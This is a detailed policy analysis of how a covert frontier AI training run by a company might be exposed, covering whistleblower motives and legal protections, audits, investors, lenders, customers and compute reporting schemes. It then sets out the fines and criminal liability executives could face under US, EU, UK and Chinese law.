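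Insiders who would not speak alone may also speak once others have. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) discusses the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose victims mostly stayed silent for decades because they feared stigma and damage to their careers. After the *New York Times* reported in 2017 that he had paid off at least eight women, dozens more came forward. The formula measures only whether a first disclosure happens, so it leaves out later ones, but these can enable a regulator to prove an allegation that the company might otherwise have denied.

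Shrinking the team changes q as well as N. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues reviewed cases from a British whistleblowing charity and found that usually only a handful of people, and sometimes only one, had known the secret. Encrypted messaging does little to protect such a whistleblower, because the employer can guess who spoke. A firm that cuts the number of people who know from 300 to 30 might reduce the risk of a leak by more than the factor of ten the formula predicts, because each of the 30 has more reason to fear being identified.

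### Who speaks and what happens to them

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whistleblowers' motives. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. Of all the cases, 53% were in businesses and 43% in government. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports. They left a field blank if the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

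At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. At least 90% worked for the organisation at fault, and roughly four-fifths of those were mid-level staff or executives. At least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. This supports the idea that people who know about a breach are much more dangerous to a firm than people who only know about a project.

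Between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers faced retaliation, 20–30% unfairly lost their jobs and 13–23% received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43–57%, though 17–30% ended up better off professionally. Whistleblowers also had to overcome social pressure and the suspicion that nobody would act on their report.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of them first told somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. A firm will therefore often get a warning before the regulator does, and may respond by correcting the breach, reporting itself or silencing the employee.

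Nineteen cases involved continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. The median duration was three years, but the mean was about seven because a few cases lasted decades. If wrongdoing ended at a constant rate with a median duration of three years, 37% would end within two years. For 300 insiders, that corresponds to a q of about 0.0008.

This is probably close to an upper limit. Beri and Baker studied only people who spoke and succeeded, so their sample contains no wrongdoing that everyone kept quiet about. They tried to correct for this by studying colleagues who had stayed silent, but the data were too sparse to publish. The study is good evidence of who speaks and why, but much weaker evidence of how often people speak. The sample also favours famous cases. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, so more than 300 people may have known, which would make q lower.

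Together with the rates from Grimes's cases, it suggests trying values of q from about 0.0001 to 0.0008. With 300 fully informed insiders, that gives a chance of exposure of roughly 5% to 37% over two years. Secrets that never came out would pull the true figure below this range, but the recent behaviour of AI employees suggests a higher one.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a case list from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, covers 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. The group says these outnumber all the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. Only 13% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to choosing famous cases. Some of the disclosures on AIWI's list concerned things a covert developer would want to hide. Anonymous Meta engineers said an unreleased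 model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was not ready, and eight people described how OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

We can't estimate q from the list, because it includes only secrets that leaked, not those that were kept. It also covers any embarrassing matter at a company, whereas q is the chance that somebody reveals one particular secret. Still, it shows that staff at leading AI firms talk to reporters, sometimes in groups of more than thirty, even when they have a lot to lose.

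### Legal protection and rewards

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe whistleblowing as a game in which an insider speaks only if she expects to be better off than if she stayed silent. Her prospects depend on whether a journalist believes her, the public takes her side and a regulator is strong enough to protect her. On this view, q depends partly on the law, so a government that wants covert runs to fail can raise q.

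Much of the debate about AI whistleblowers concerns dangers that are not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that American protections for private-sector workers generally cover only reports of specific kinds of lawbreaking, which leaves out most warnings about AI safety. That gap is less serious for a covert run, which by definition breaks a rule. But an employee may not be sure whether the firm's silence is lawful, so it matters whether the law protects employees who reasonably but mistakenly believe the firm has committed a violation.

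California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports of a breach of the Act, or of a danger that reaches its "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Other employees, such as accountants and data-centre technicians, can rely on the state's general labour code, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of law.

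New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, had no whistleblower section when the legislature passed it in 2025. Workers there rely on Section 740 of the state's labour law. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct.

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive covers employees, former staff, contractors and people who work for suppliers, so it reaches most of the groups that would know about a secret data centre. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

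The United States had no federal law written for AI whistleblowers when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the proposals in August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would let employees report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety without having to show that anyone broke the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A separate bill would protect people who report wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

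Few of these rules provide for paying whistleblowers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can pay them. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the SEC may award whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. The information has to concern securities law, so a report of a covert training run would qualify only if the firm had also misled its investors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed similar percentages for people who report violations of chip export controls.

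An AI researcher may need a large reward to gain financially from reporting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024. At the SEC's percentages, it would take a sanction of $7 million to $20 million to produce a reward that size. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a higher share than the SEC does unless the sanctions are large enough to compensate. Only four of their 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small role of money in their sample is weak evidence of what a well-funded scheme could achieve. They also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report.

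Employees also need a reasonable chance of receiving a reward. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Most tips are useless, so a true report has better odds than these figures suggest, but critics quoted by Beri and Baker say that the 30 to 50 staff who sift the tips are far too few. Debevoise adds that awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. If a regulator might overlook a tip, the estimator has to lower q.

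A US Department of Justice pilot programme pays individuals for information about misconduct that the government doesn't already have. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can expect to avoid prosecution if it meets the other conditions, even if the whistleblower went to the government first. Debevoise warns that this gives both whistleblowers and companies a reason to report quickly. If a firm's covert training run amounted to a crime, one employee's complaint to a manager could start the 120-day period.

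### Departures, agreements and the hunt for leaks

Departures raise the chance of exposure because former employees still know about the run. Suppose 15% of a 300-person team leaves each year and the firm replaces them. After two years, about 390 people know about the run, and together they have had to keep it secret for 690 person-years, compared with 600 if nobody had left. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the run (q = 0.001), the departures raise the total chance of exposure from 45% to 50%. It rises further if former employees are more likely to talk than current ones.

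Competitors give AI researchers plenty of reasons to move. Beri and Baker mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also describe the industry as tight-knit, with much gossip in San Francisco. California voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a rival, so a firm there can't rely on them to keep its insiders. Senior people leave too. AIWI's list includes reports from February 2026 that half of xAI's founding team had left. A new employer has no duty to tell the regulator what a recruit reveals, but it may welcome an investigation of a competitor.

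A confidentiality agreement can forbid a departing researcher to give trade secrets to a rival or the press, but it can't lawfully stop the researcher from taking evidence of a crime to the authorities. American trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a report to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Debevoise observes, however, that the agency now brings fewer cases under the rule. SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent the employees it covers from making protected disclosures.

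OpenAI's agreements tested these limits in 2024. Kokotajlo risked losing his equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. Terms like these may silence people even if no court would enforce them, because employees have to be confident or rich enough to risk breaking them.

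Companies also try to identify leakers. AIWI cites press reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with the internal material to find which employees had access to the leaked information. Such a tool would make it easier to identify a leaker even in a large company, so AI may make employees less willing to speak as well as reduce the number who know about a secret training run.

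In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The researchers published a letter about their dismissal, and one said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this and spoke of "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, according to *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A dismissal may frighten the remaining staff, but it also creates former employees with less to lose, so the effect on secrecy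 is uncertain.

A resignation can attract attention without revealing any secret. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three US senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026, and that unnamed sources said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated it. A firm secretly training a model would have to worry about departures like this even if the employee revealed nothing confidential, because they give officials a reason to ask questions.

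The lawful way for a firm to keep people is to pay them well, and the estimate should count this as a separate cost. If a firm paid 300 insiders an extra $200,000 a year for two years, it would spend $120 million, nearly twice the roughly $63 million that chips, site and electricity cost for the 26,000-H100 run above California's threshold. The extra pay would reduce departures, but it would do less to deter insiders who act on conscience, the most common motive in Beri and Baker's cases. A government can pay its insiders less because it can threaten them with prison for talking.

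## Investors, auditors, lenders and customers

Even if its engineers stay quiet, a firm still has to record what a covert training run cost. Auditors, lenders and shareholders can see some of those records, but they can learn how much the firm spends on computing far more easily than what the computing is for. If the run is small compared with the firm's lawful research, it may go unnoticed in the accounts without any false entries. Contracts with lenders and customers are not much more likely to expose the run, but they can make discovery very expensive for the firm.

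### A billion dollars in the books

Suppose a firm spends $1 billion on computing for a run it should have reported. An open run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $63 million, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 100,000 H100s running for a year. If the firm rents the chips, the money appears as cloud bills under research expenses. If it buys them and builds a site, it needs about $4.6 billion up front, because it is paying for chips and buildings that outlast the run. It then records the purchase as an asset and depreciates it over several years.

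| Entry | Amount | Who sees it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills, if the firm rents | $1 billion | Cloud provider, finance staff, auditor | The provider bills for chips and hours; the auditor checks the bills against contracts and payments |
| Servers, if the firm buys | $3.1 billion at the start | Board, supplier, lender, auditor | The board approves large commitments; the supplier checks export rules; the auditor tests whether the servers exist |
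| Site | $1.5 billion at the start | Board, builders, permit office, lender | The permit office applies planning and environmental rules |
| Depreciation of servers | About $625 million a year for five years | Finance staff, auditor | The auditor judges whether five years is a reasonable life |
| Electricity | About $60 million | Utility, finance staff | The utility meters and bills |
| Payments for all of these | As above | The firm's bank | The bank reports payments that suggest a crime |

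Whether $1 billion stands out depends on the rest of the budget. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026 alone. The hidden billion would be 5% of the first sum and 11% of the second. (Nothing suggests that either company has hidden a run. They are useful examples because so much of their finances has become public.)

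Boards usually approve yearly budgets and large supply contracts and let managers decide which models to train, so a director could read every board paper and not know about a particular training run.

### What an auditor tests

An auditor gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large or serious enough to mislead investors. The auditor can check computing costs without knowing what the chips calculated, by comparing invoices with contracts and payments, asking suppliers to confirm what the firm owes, and perhaps inspecting a sample of servers.

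OpenAI's leaked audited accounts aren't detailed enough to reveal one undeclared training run. They show that the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, but Zitron could only say that this was most likely the cost of training.

Auditors often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of profit is immaterial. A billion dollars would be 4.8% of OpenAI's $20.92 billion operating loss in 2025. The SEC has warned since 1999 that a smaller misstatement can still be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. But a firm that records its spending on a secret training run as research computing has made no misstatement. Labeling the spending as customer service, or routing it through a shell company, creates a false entry that an auditor can find and is in some cases a crime. Audits are therefore more dangerous to a firm that disguises its spending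 than to one that doesn't mention the run.

The firm does have to lie at one point, when its auditors ask managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed any violations of law that could affect the accounts. Auditors also put similar questions to the firm's lawyers. If the auditor of a listed American company learns of a probable illegal act, it must tell management and the board's audit committee. If the act is material and senior managers don't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report. These duties start only when the auditor comes across some sign of a violation.

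### Private and listed developers

Most of the leading American developers are now listed or belong to listed companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but it submitted a confidential draft IPO filing in June and announced it because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

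A private American company generally doesn't have to publish its accounts. Its investors get information through contracts and due diligence, the checks they make before investing. They ask for accounts, major contracts and a list of legal disputes, and the company usually warrants in the purchase agreement that it complies with the law. How much they learn depends on what they ask. A firm that had secretly trained a frontier model could easily give a general assurance of compliance, but it would have to confess or lie if investors asked directly whether it had trained any model above a legal threshold without notifying the regulator.

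Listing on a stock exchange gives more people a reason to ask questions about a company. Underwriters, the banks that sell the new shares, can be liable for false statements in the prospectus unless they have made a reasonable investigation. The company must also publish its important contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing came with 33 exhibits, including a credit agreement, a chip lease and an investors' rights agreement. But SEC rules allow a company to black out confidential terms that are not material, and Anthropic withheld the price per group of chips and the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding. An outsider would need such figures to compare the computing a firm buys with the training runs it declares.

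A supplier's filing sometimes discloses a purchase that the buyer has not. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that Anthropic's contract to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing became public through SpaceX's filing, before Anthropic had published its own. Whether a firm can keep a purchase secret therefore also depends on whether its suppliers are publicly listed. Under that contract, $1 billion buys only 24 days of computing, so even a published total could conceal a large training run.

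Developers that have to keep raising money face these checks repeatedly. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, says that AI companies need more investment because revenue isn't keeping pace with spending. A rich developer can still pay for one training run in cash, even though its long-term plans depend on new investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, against computing commitments of about $800 billion.

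Suspicious shareholders may also have little power to act. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest generally elects a majority of the board. The trust might object to a covert run on safety grounds, but only if someone told it about the run. A government has no shareholders and can pay from a secret budget.

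### Loans and insurance

Loan agreements contain covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep until it has repaid the money. The borrower typically states that it complies with the law and that its accounts are accurate, repeats this whenever it draws more money, and sends the lender regular compliance certificates. Many agreements excuse breaches too small to have a "material adverse effect" on the business, so failing to notify a regulator might not count until the regulator acts. Once a breach counts, the lender may be able to stop lending or demand early repayment, and a default on one loan often allows the borrower's other lenders to do the same.

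Anthropic's contracts give some idea of the sums at stake. Broadcom, a chip designer, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The higher rate adds $40 million a year in interest for each $1 billion of notes. A covert training run would trigger it only if the run fell within the contract's definition of a breach. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a developer with similar terms could lose investment as well as income if customers left.

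Insurers that cover directors against lawsuits usually ask whether anyone at the company knows of facts that could lead to a claim. If someone at the firm knows about the secret training run and the firm answers no, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy when a claim arrives. Policies also tend to exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, so the directors would lose their cover then too.

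### Cloud providers and customers

A developer that rents its chips could lose access to them. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer whose activity could expose Amazon to liability, and terminate immediately to comply with the law or a government request. Large developers negotiate their own terms, which can make it even easier for the provider to leave. The SpaceX contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. SpaceX would not have to prove a breach, but it would lose $15 billion a year, which gives it a strong reason to accept a customer's explanation.

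Business customers often require a supplier to warrant that it complies with applicable law, and many can terminate the contract for a material breach. Some also have audit rights, but these normally cover security and the handling of the customer's own data, so a bank that audits its AI supplier would probably not find an undeclared training run. If a regulator later announced that the supplier had broken the law, the bank could use the warranty to end the contract early, or choose not to renew it.

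Losing a small share of its customers would cost a firm more than the secret training run. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business clients, more than 1,000 of which were each spending over $1 million a year by April 2026. At the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, business clients would bring in about $54 billion a year, and losing 2% of that for one year would cost about $1.1 billion. The damage would be smaller than the lost revenue, since the firm would no longer have to serve those customers. If serving them cost half of what they paid, the firm would have to lose about 4% of its business revenue to match the $1 billion spent on the run.

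Unlike private customers, American government agencies can suspend or debar a contractor for offences that show a lack of business integrity. The exclusion usually lasts up to three years and applies across the federal government. A proven breach of an AI law might also alarm private customers, but there is not yet enough evidence for a cost estimate to assume that they would leave in large numbers.

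### Theranos

Investors and partners backed Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, because they relied on one another's judgement. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Investors put in more than $700 million, and by 2014 they valued the company at about $9 billion. Theranos's own device could perform only a few of the tests, and the company ran most of the rest on commercial machines.

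The SEC later alleged that Theranos had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when its operations brought in little more than $100,000. A call to its main partner would probably have raised doubts. A manager at the DeVos family's investment firm, which put in $100 million, testified that the firm avoided deeper checks for fear of losing its place in the deal. The pharmacy chain Walgreens sold the tests in its shops even though Theranos had refused to let Walgreens's consultant into the laboratory. The board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger but hardly anyone who knew about blood tests, and Holmes controlled nearly all the votes.

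Employees, rather than investors, reported the problems at Theranos. Tyler Shultz, a director's grandson, and Erika Cheung complained to regulators, and both talked to the reporter John Carreyrou, who published his first article in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. Federal inspectors reported in January 2016 that faults in the laboratory put patients in immediate danger. Walgreens ended its partnership with Theranos that June and later sued for $140 million. Theranos closed in 2018.

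Better due diligence would have exposed Theranos more easily than it would expose a covert training run. Theranos had to exaggerate its revenue and results because its product didn't work, whereas a successful covert run produces a working model and may leave accurate accounts. An AI developer could, however, deflect questions as Theranos did, by citing trade secrets, and with much more justification.

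### Would investors mind?

Some investors might prefer not to ask about secret training. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The buyers had accepted redacted contracts and very little control. At that valuation, a model that made the company worth 1% more would bring shareholders $20 billion, twenty times the cost of the hidden computing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will fall behind its rivals if this fails. Shareholders who believe that would value a new model even if the company used it only for research.

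The trouble is that shareholders can't reward a model they don't know about. If the firm tells a few of them, each becomes an insider, and a listed American company may not selectively give investors material information. The benefit would have to show up in better products or cheaper research, which takes longer. Exposure works faster, and a 5% fall from $2 trillion would wipe out $100 billion. (An estimator should not add that fall to fines and lost sales, because the share price drops largely in expectation of them.)

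Investors seem most likely to tolerate a missed report that carries a modest fine. They have much less to gain from secret training if a ban would stop the firm from using the model once the authorities found it.

### Anti-money-laundering checks for computing

Banks must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments without warning the customer. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar "know your customer" rules for companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. A broader system could combine company registers, import records, building permits, electricity demand and job advertisements, so investigators could connect a shell company's server order with a new building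 elsewhere.

In some respects, this approach suits computing better than it suits money. A regulator would need reports from only a few large providers, and their billing records show the most FLOP a customer's run could have used, whereas banks have no comparable measure of crime.

A reporting threshold in dollars would work badly, since a run that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $6 million. A threshold in chip-days would catch small or unknown customers, but the largest developers would pass it constantly. With 1.7 million H100 equivalents, OpenAI could use the 234,000 chip-days behind the EU's threshold in about 3.3 hours, much of it to serve customers. Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own chips, so they would be reporting on themselves. Too many reports would also be a problem. American banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and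 investigators can follow up only a fraction of them. Such a scheme would therefore help detect an unknown developer renting through front companies, but would be nearly useless for finding a hidden run inside a well-known lab.

To find that run, inspectors would need records of computing use as well as financial accounts. Baker and colleagues describe how power meters and other sensors could estimate the total computing a data centre has done. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work to confirm that it was genuine, then check whether the declared work added up to that total. A large unexplained remainder would suggest an undeclared run. The method still has unsolved technical problems and would probably need separate, trusted computers for the checking. Until those problems are solved, regulators could require developers to report how many chip-hours they use for training, serving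 customers and other purposes, and to have an outside auditor test the figures. The auditor would rely largely on the developer's own logs, so a dishonest firm could mislabel the run, but doing so would create a false record that its staff could notice.

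## Fines, criminal charges and personal liability for executives

In December 2026, training a frontier model without declaring it was not in itself a crime in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom or China. A firm that breaks a reporting rule risks fines and limits on its sales. Its executives risk prison mostly for lying, signing false documents or destroying evidence to keep the run hidden.

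### Whether silence is a crime

No federal law requires American developers to declare a training run. Executive Order 14110 came closest to such a law. It imposed a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which allows up to a year in prison for anyone who wilfully withholds required information. That duty ended when the order was revoked.

California and New York treat a breach as a civil matter. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. A developer can be penalized for withholding a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own safety framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller firms have some of the same duties but face no fine under it. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules,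 which the state will enforce from January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The EU's fines for developers of general-purpose models are administrative, and the AI Act sets no prison sentences. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer that infringed the rules "intentionally or negligently", so a firm that carelessly miscounted its compute could be fined too. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information.

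The United Kingdom has no statutory duty to report a training run, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. China requires security assessments and filings for some generative AI services, but its 2023 rules exempt AI that a firm develops but does not offer to the public. In China, network service providers who refuse an order to carry out their security duties commit a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The risk there may be greater than under the written rules alone, because Chinese officials have wide discretion over technology companies.

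A treaty banning large training runs would probably make the run itself a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to criminalize the activities it prohibits.

### What the company could lose

SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a large developer left a secret model out of its quarterly risk summaries for two years, and the courts counted each summary as a separate violation, it would owe at most $8 million in California and $22 million in New York. The combined $30 million is nearly half the $63 million cost of an open run of 10^26 FLOP, but 3% of the $1 billion cost of the run in the earlier example.

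New York can also fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates there without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, offices and contacts, not training runs, so a firm with a covert run has no reason to avoid filing it.

Legislators have considered fines that rise with the cost of a training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier California bill with fines of up to 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a training run with $1 billion in computing costs, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

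The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, about 24 times the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run and one and a half times that of the $1 billion run. That exceeds the computing cost of any run below roughly 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The €15 million maximum applies to firms with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up that trains just above the EU's threshold would spend about $6 million on the run, less than half the maximum fine.

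The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The power is too new to have a record of fines, but data-protection law, where the maximum is 4% of turnover, offers a rough guide. The largest data-protection fine as of 2025, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was a little over a quarter of the maximum. A quarter of $1.5 billion is about $400 million, which seems a reasonable middle estimate for a serious breach.

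Restrictions on sales could cost a firm more than the maximum fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* page states that the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses. Suppose the firm earns a fifth of its $50 billion revenue in the EU and keeps half of that as profit before fixed costs. Losing the whole EU market would then cost it $5 billion a year, so its losses would exceed the maximum fine in less than four months. The loss would be much smaller if customers could switch to one of the firm's older models.

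The table puts these figures together for the firm with $50 billion in revenue.

| Loss | EU rules do not apply | Moderate EU case | Severe EU case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York penalties | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| EU fine | None | $400 million | $1.5 billion |
| Profit lost through EU restrictions | None | None | $2.5 billion (six months) |
| Total | $30 million | About $430 million | About $4 billion |

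The first column applies to a firm that uses its secret model only in-house, if the AI Act's research exemption covers it. Its legal loss may be less than a hundredth of that of a firm that sells the model in Europe. The totals exclude lawyers' fees, lawsuits and criminal fines. If an estimate already includes the business lost when European customers leave, adding it here would count it twice.

### How executives become criminally liable

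Hiding a training run for years involves giving false answers and keeping false records, which American criminal law punishes much more harshly than failing to report the run.

| Offence | Statute | State of mind prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to the federal government | 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Knowingly and wilfully lied about or concealed a material fact | 5 years |
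| Securities fraud | 15 U.S.C. § 78ff | Wilfully broke the rules against deceiving investors | 20 years |
| Securities fraud, listed companies | 18 U.S.C. § 1348 | Knowingly took part in a scheme, intending to defraud | 25 years |
| False certification of accounts | 18 U.S.C. § 1350 | Knew the report did not meet the legal requirements | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
| Falsifying or destroying records | 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | Acted knowingly, intending to impede a federal matter | 20 years |
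| Obstructing an agency or Congress | 18 U.S.C. § 1505 | Acted corruptly, meaning with an improper purpose | 5 years |
| Export-control violation | 50 U.S.C. § 4819 | Acted wilfully | 20 years |

The law on false statements covers lies to federal bodies, so it would not normally apply to a false summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. It covers concealment only where the person had a legal duty to disclose, and firms have no federal duty to disclose training runs. A firm hiding a training run would be at risk under this law once a federal agency asked, for any reason, what it had trained.

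In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that leaving out information breaks the main securities fraud rule only if the omission makes a statement misleading. Executives who told investors that the firm reported all its large training runs to regulators, while hiding one, could face serious legal consequences if the hidden run was material. The rule covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones.

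Only the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company sign the certification that its accounts are fair in all material respects. The certification is false if somebody has disguised the spending or the firm has left out a legal risk large enough to matter to investors.

The ban on falsifying records is broader because prosecutors can use it even if no investigation had begun when the executive acted, as long as the executive had one in mind. Export offences arise only if the project sends controlled chips or technology abroad without a licence.

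Prosecutors can often charge the company too, since under American law a firm is generally responsible for crimes its employees commit at work partly for its benefit. A court can fine the company up to twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss to others, so the fine has no fixed ceiling, unlike the penalties in SB 53.

Other countries have similar offences. In the United Kingdom, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause a loss, and carries up to ten years in prison. In China, managers responsible for falsifying or withholding information that a company must disclose to shareholders or the public can face up to ten years. EU members must set a maximum sentence of at least four years for serious, intentional market manipulation.

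The likelihood of a case depends on who runs the agencies. The law firm Debevoise noted in March 2026 that the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, but warned that the time limit for fraud cases would outlast the administration. American prosecutors generally have five years from the crime to bring charges, or six for securities fraud, so an executive who hides a training run under a lenient government may be prosecuted under a stricter one.

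### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Supermicro in the largest American prosecution over diverted AI chips. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and the defendants had many of them sent to China without a licence. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the group forged records and showed inspectors thousands of fake servers.

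All three men face charges of conspiring to violate export controls (up to 20 years in prison), to smuggle goods (up to five) and to defraud the United States (up to five). Sun pleaded guilty in October, and his plea included a fourth count of conspiring to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The indictment alleges that he lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection.

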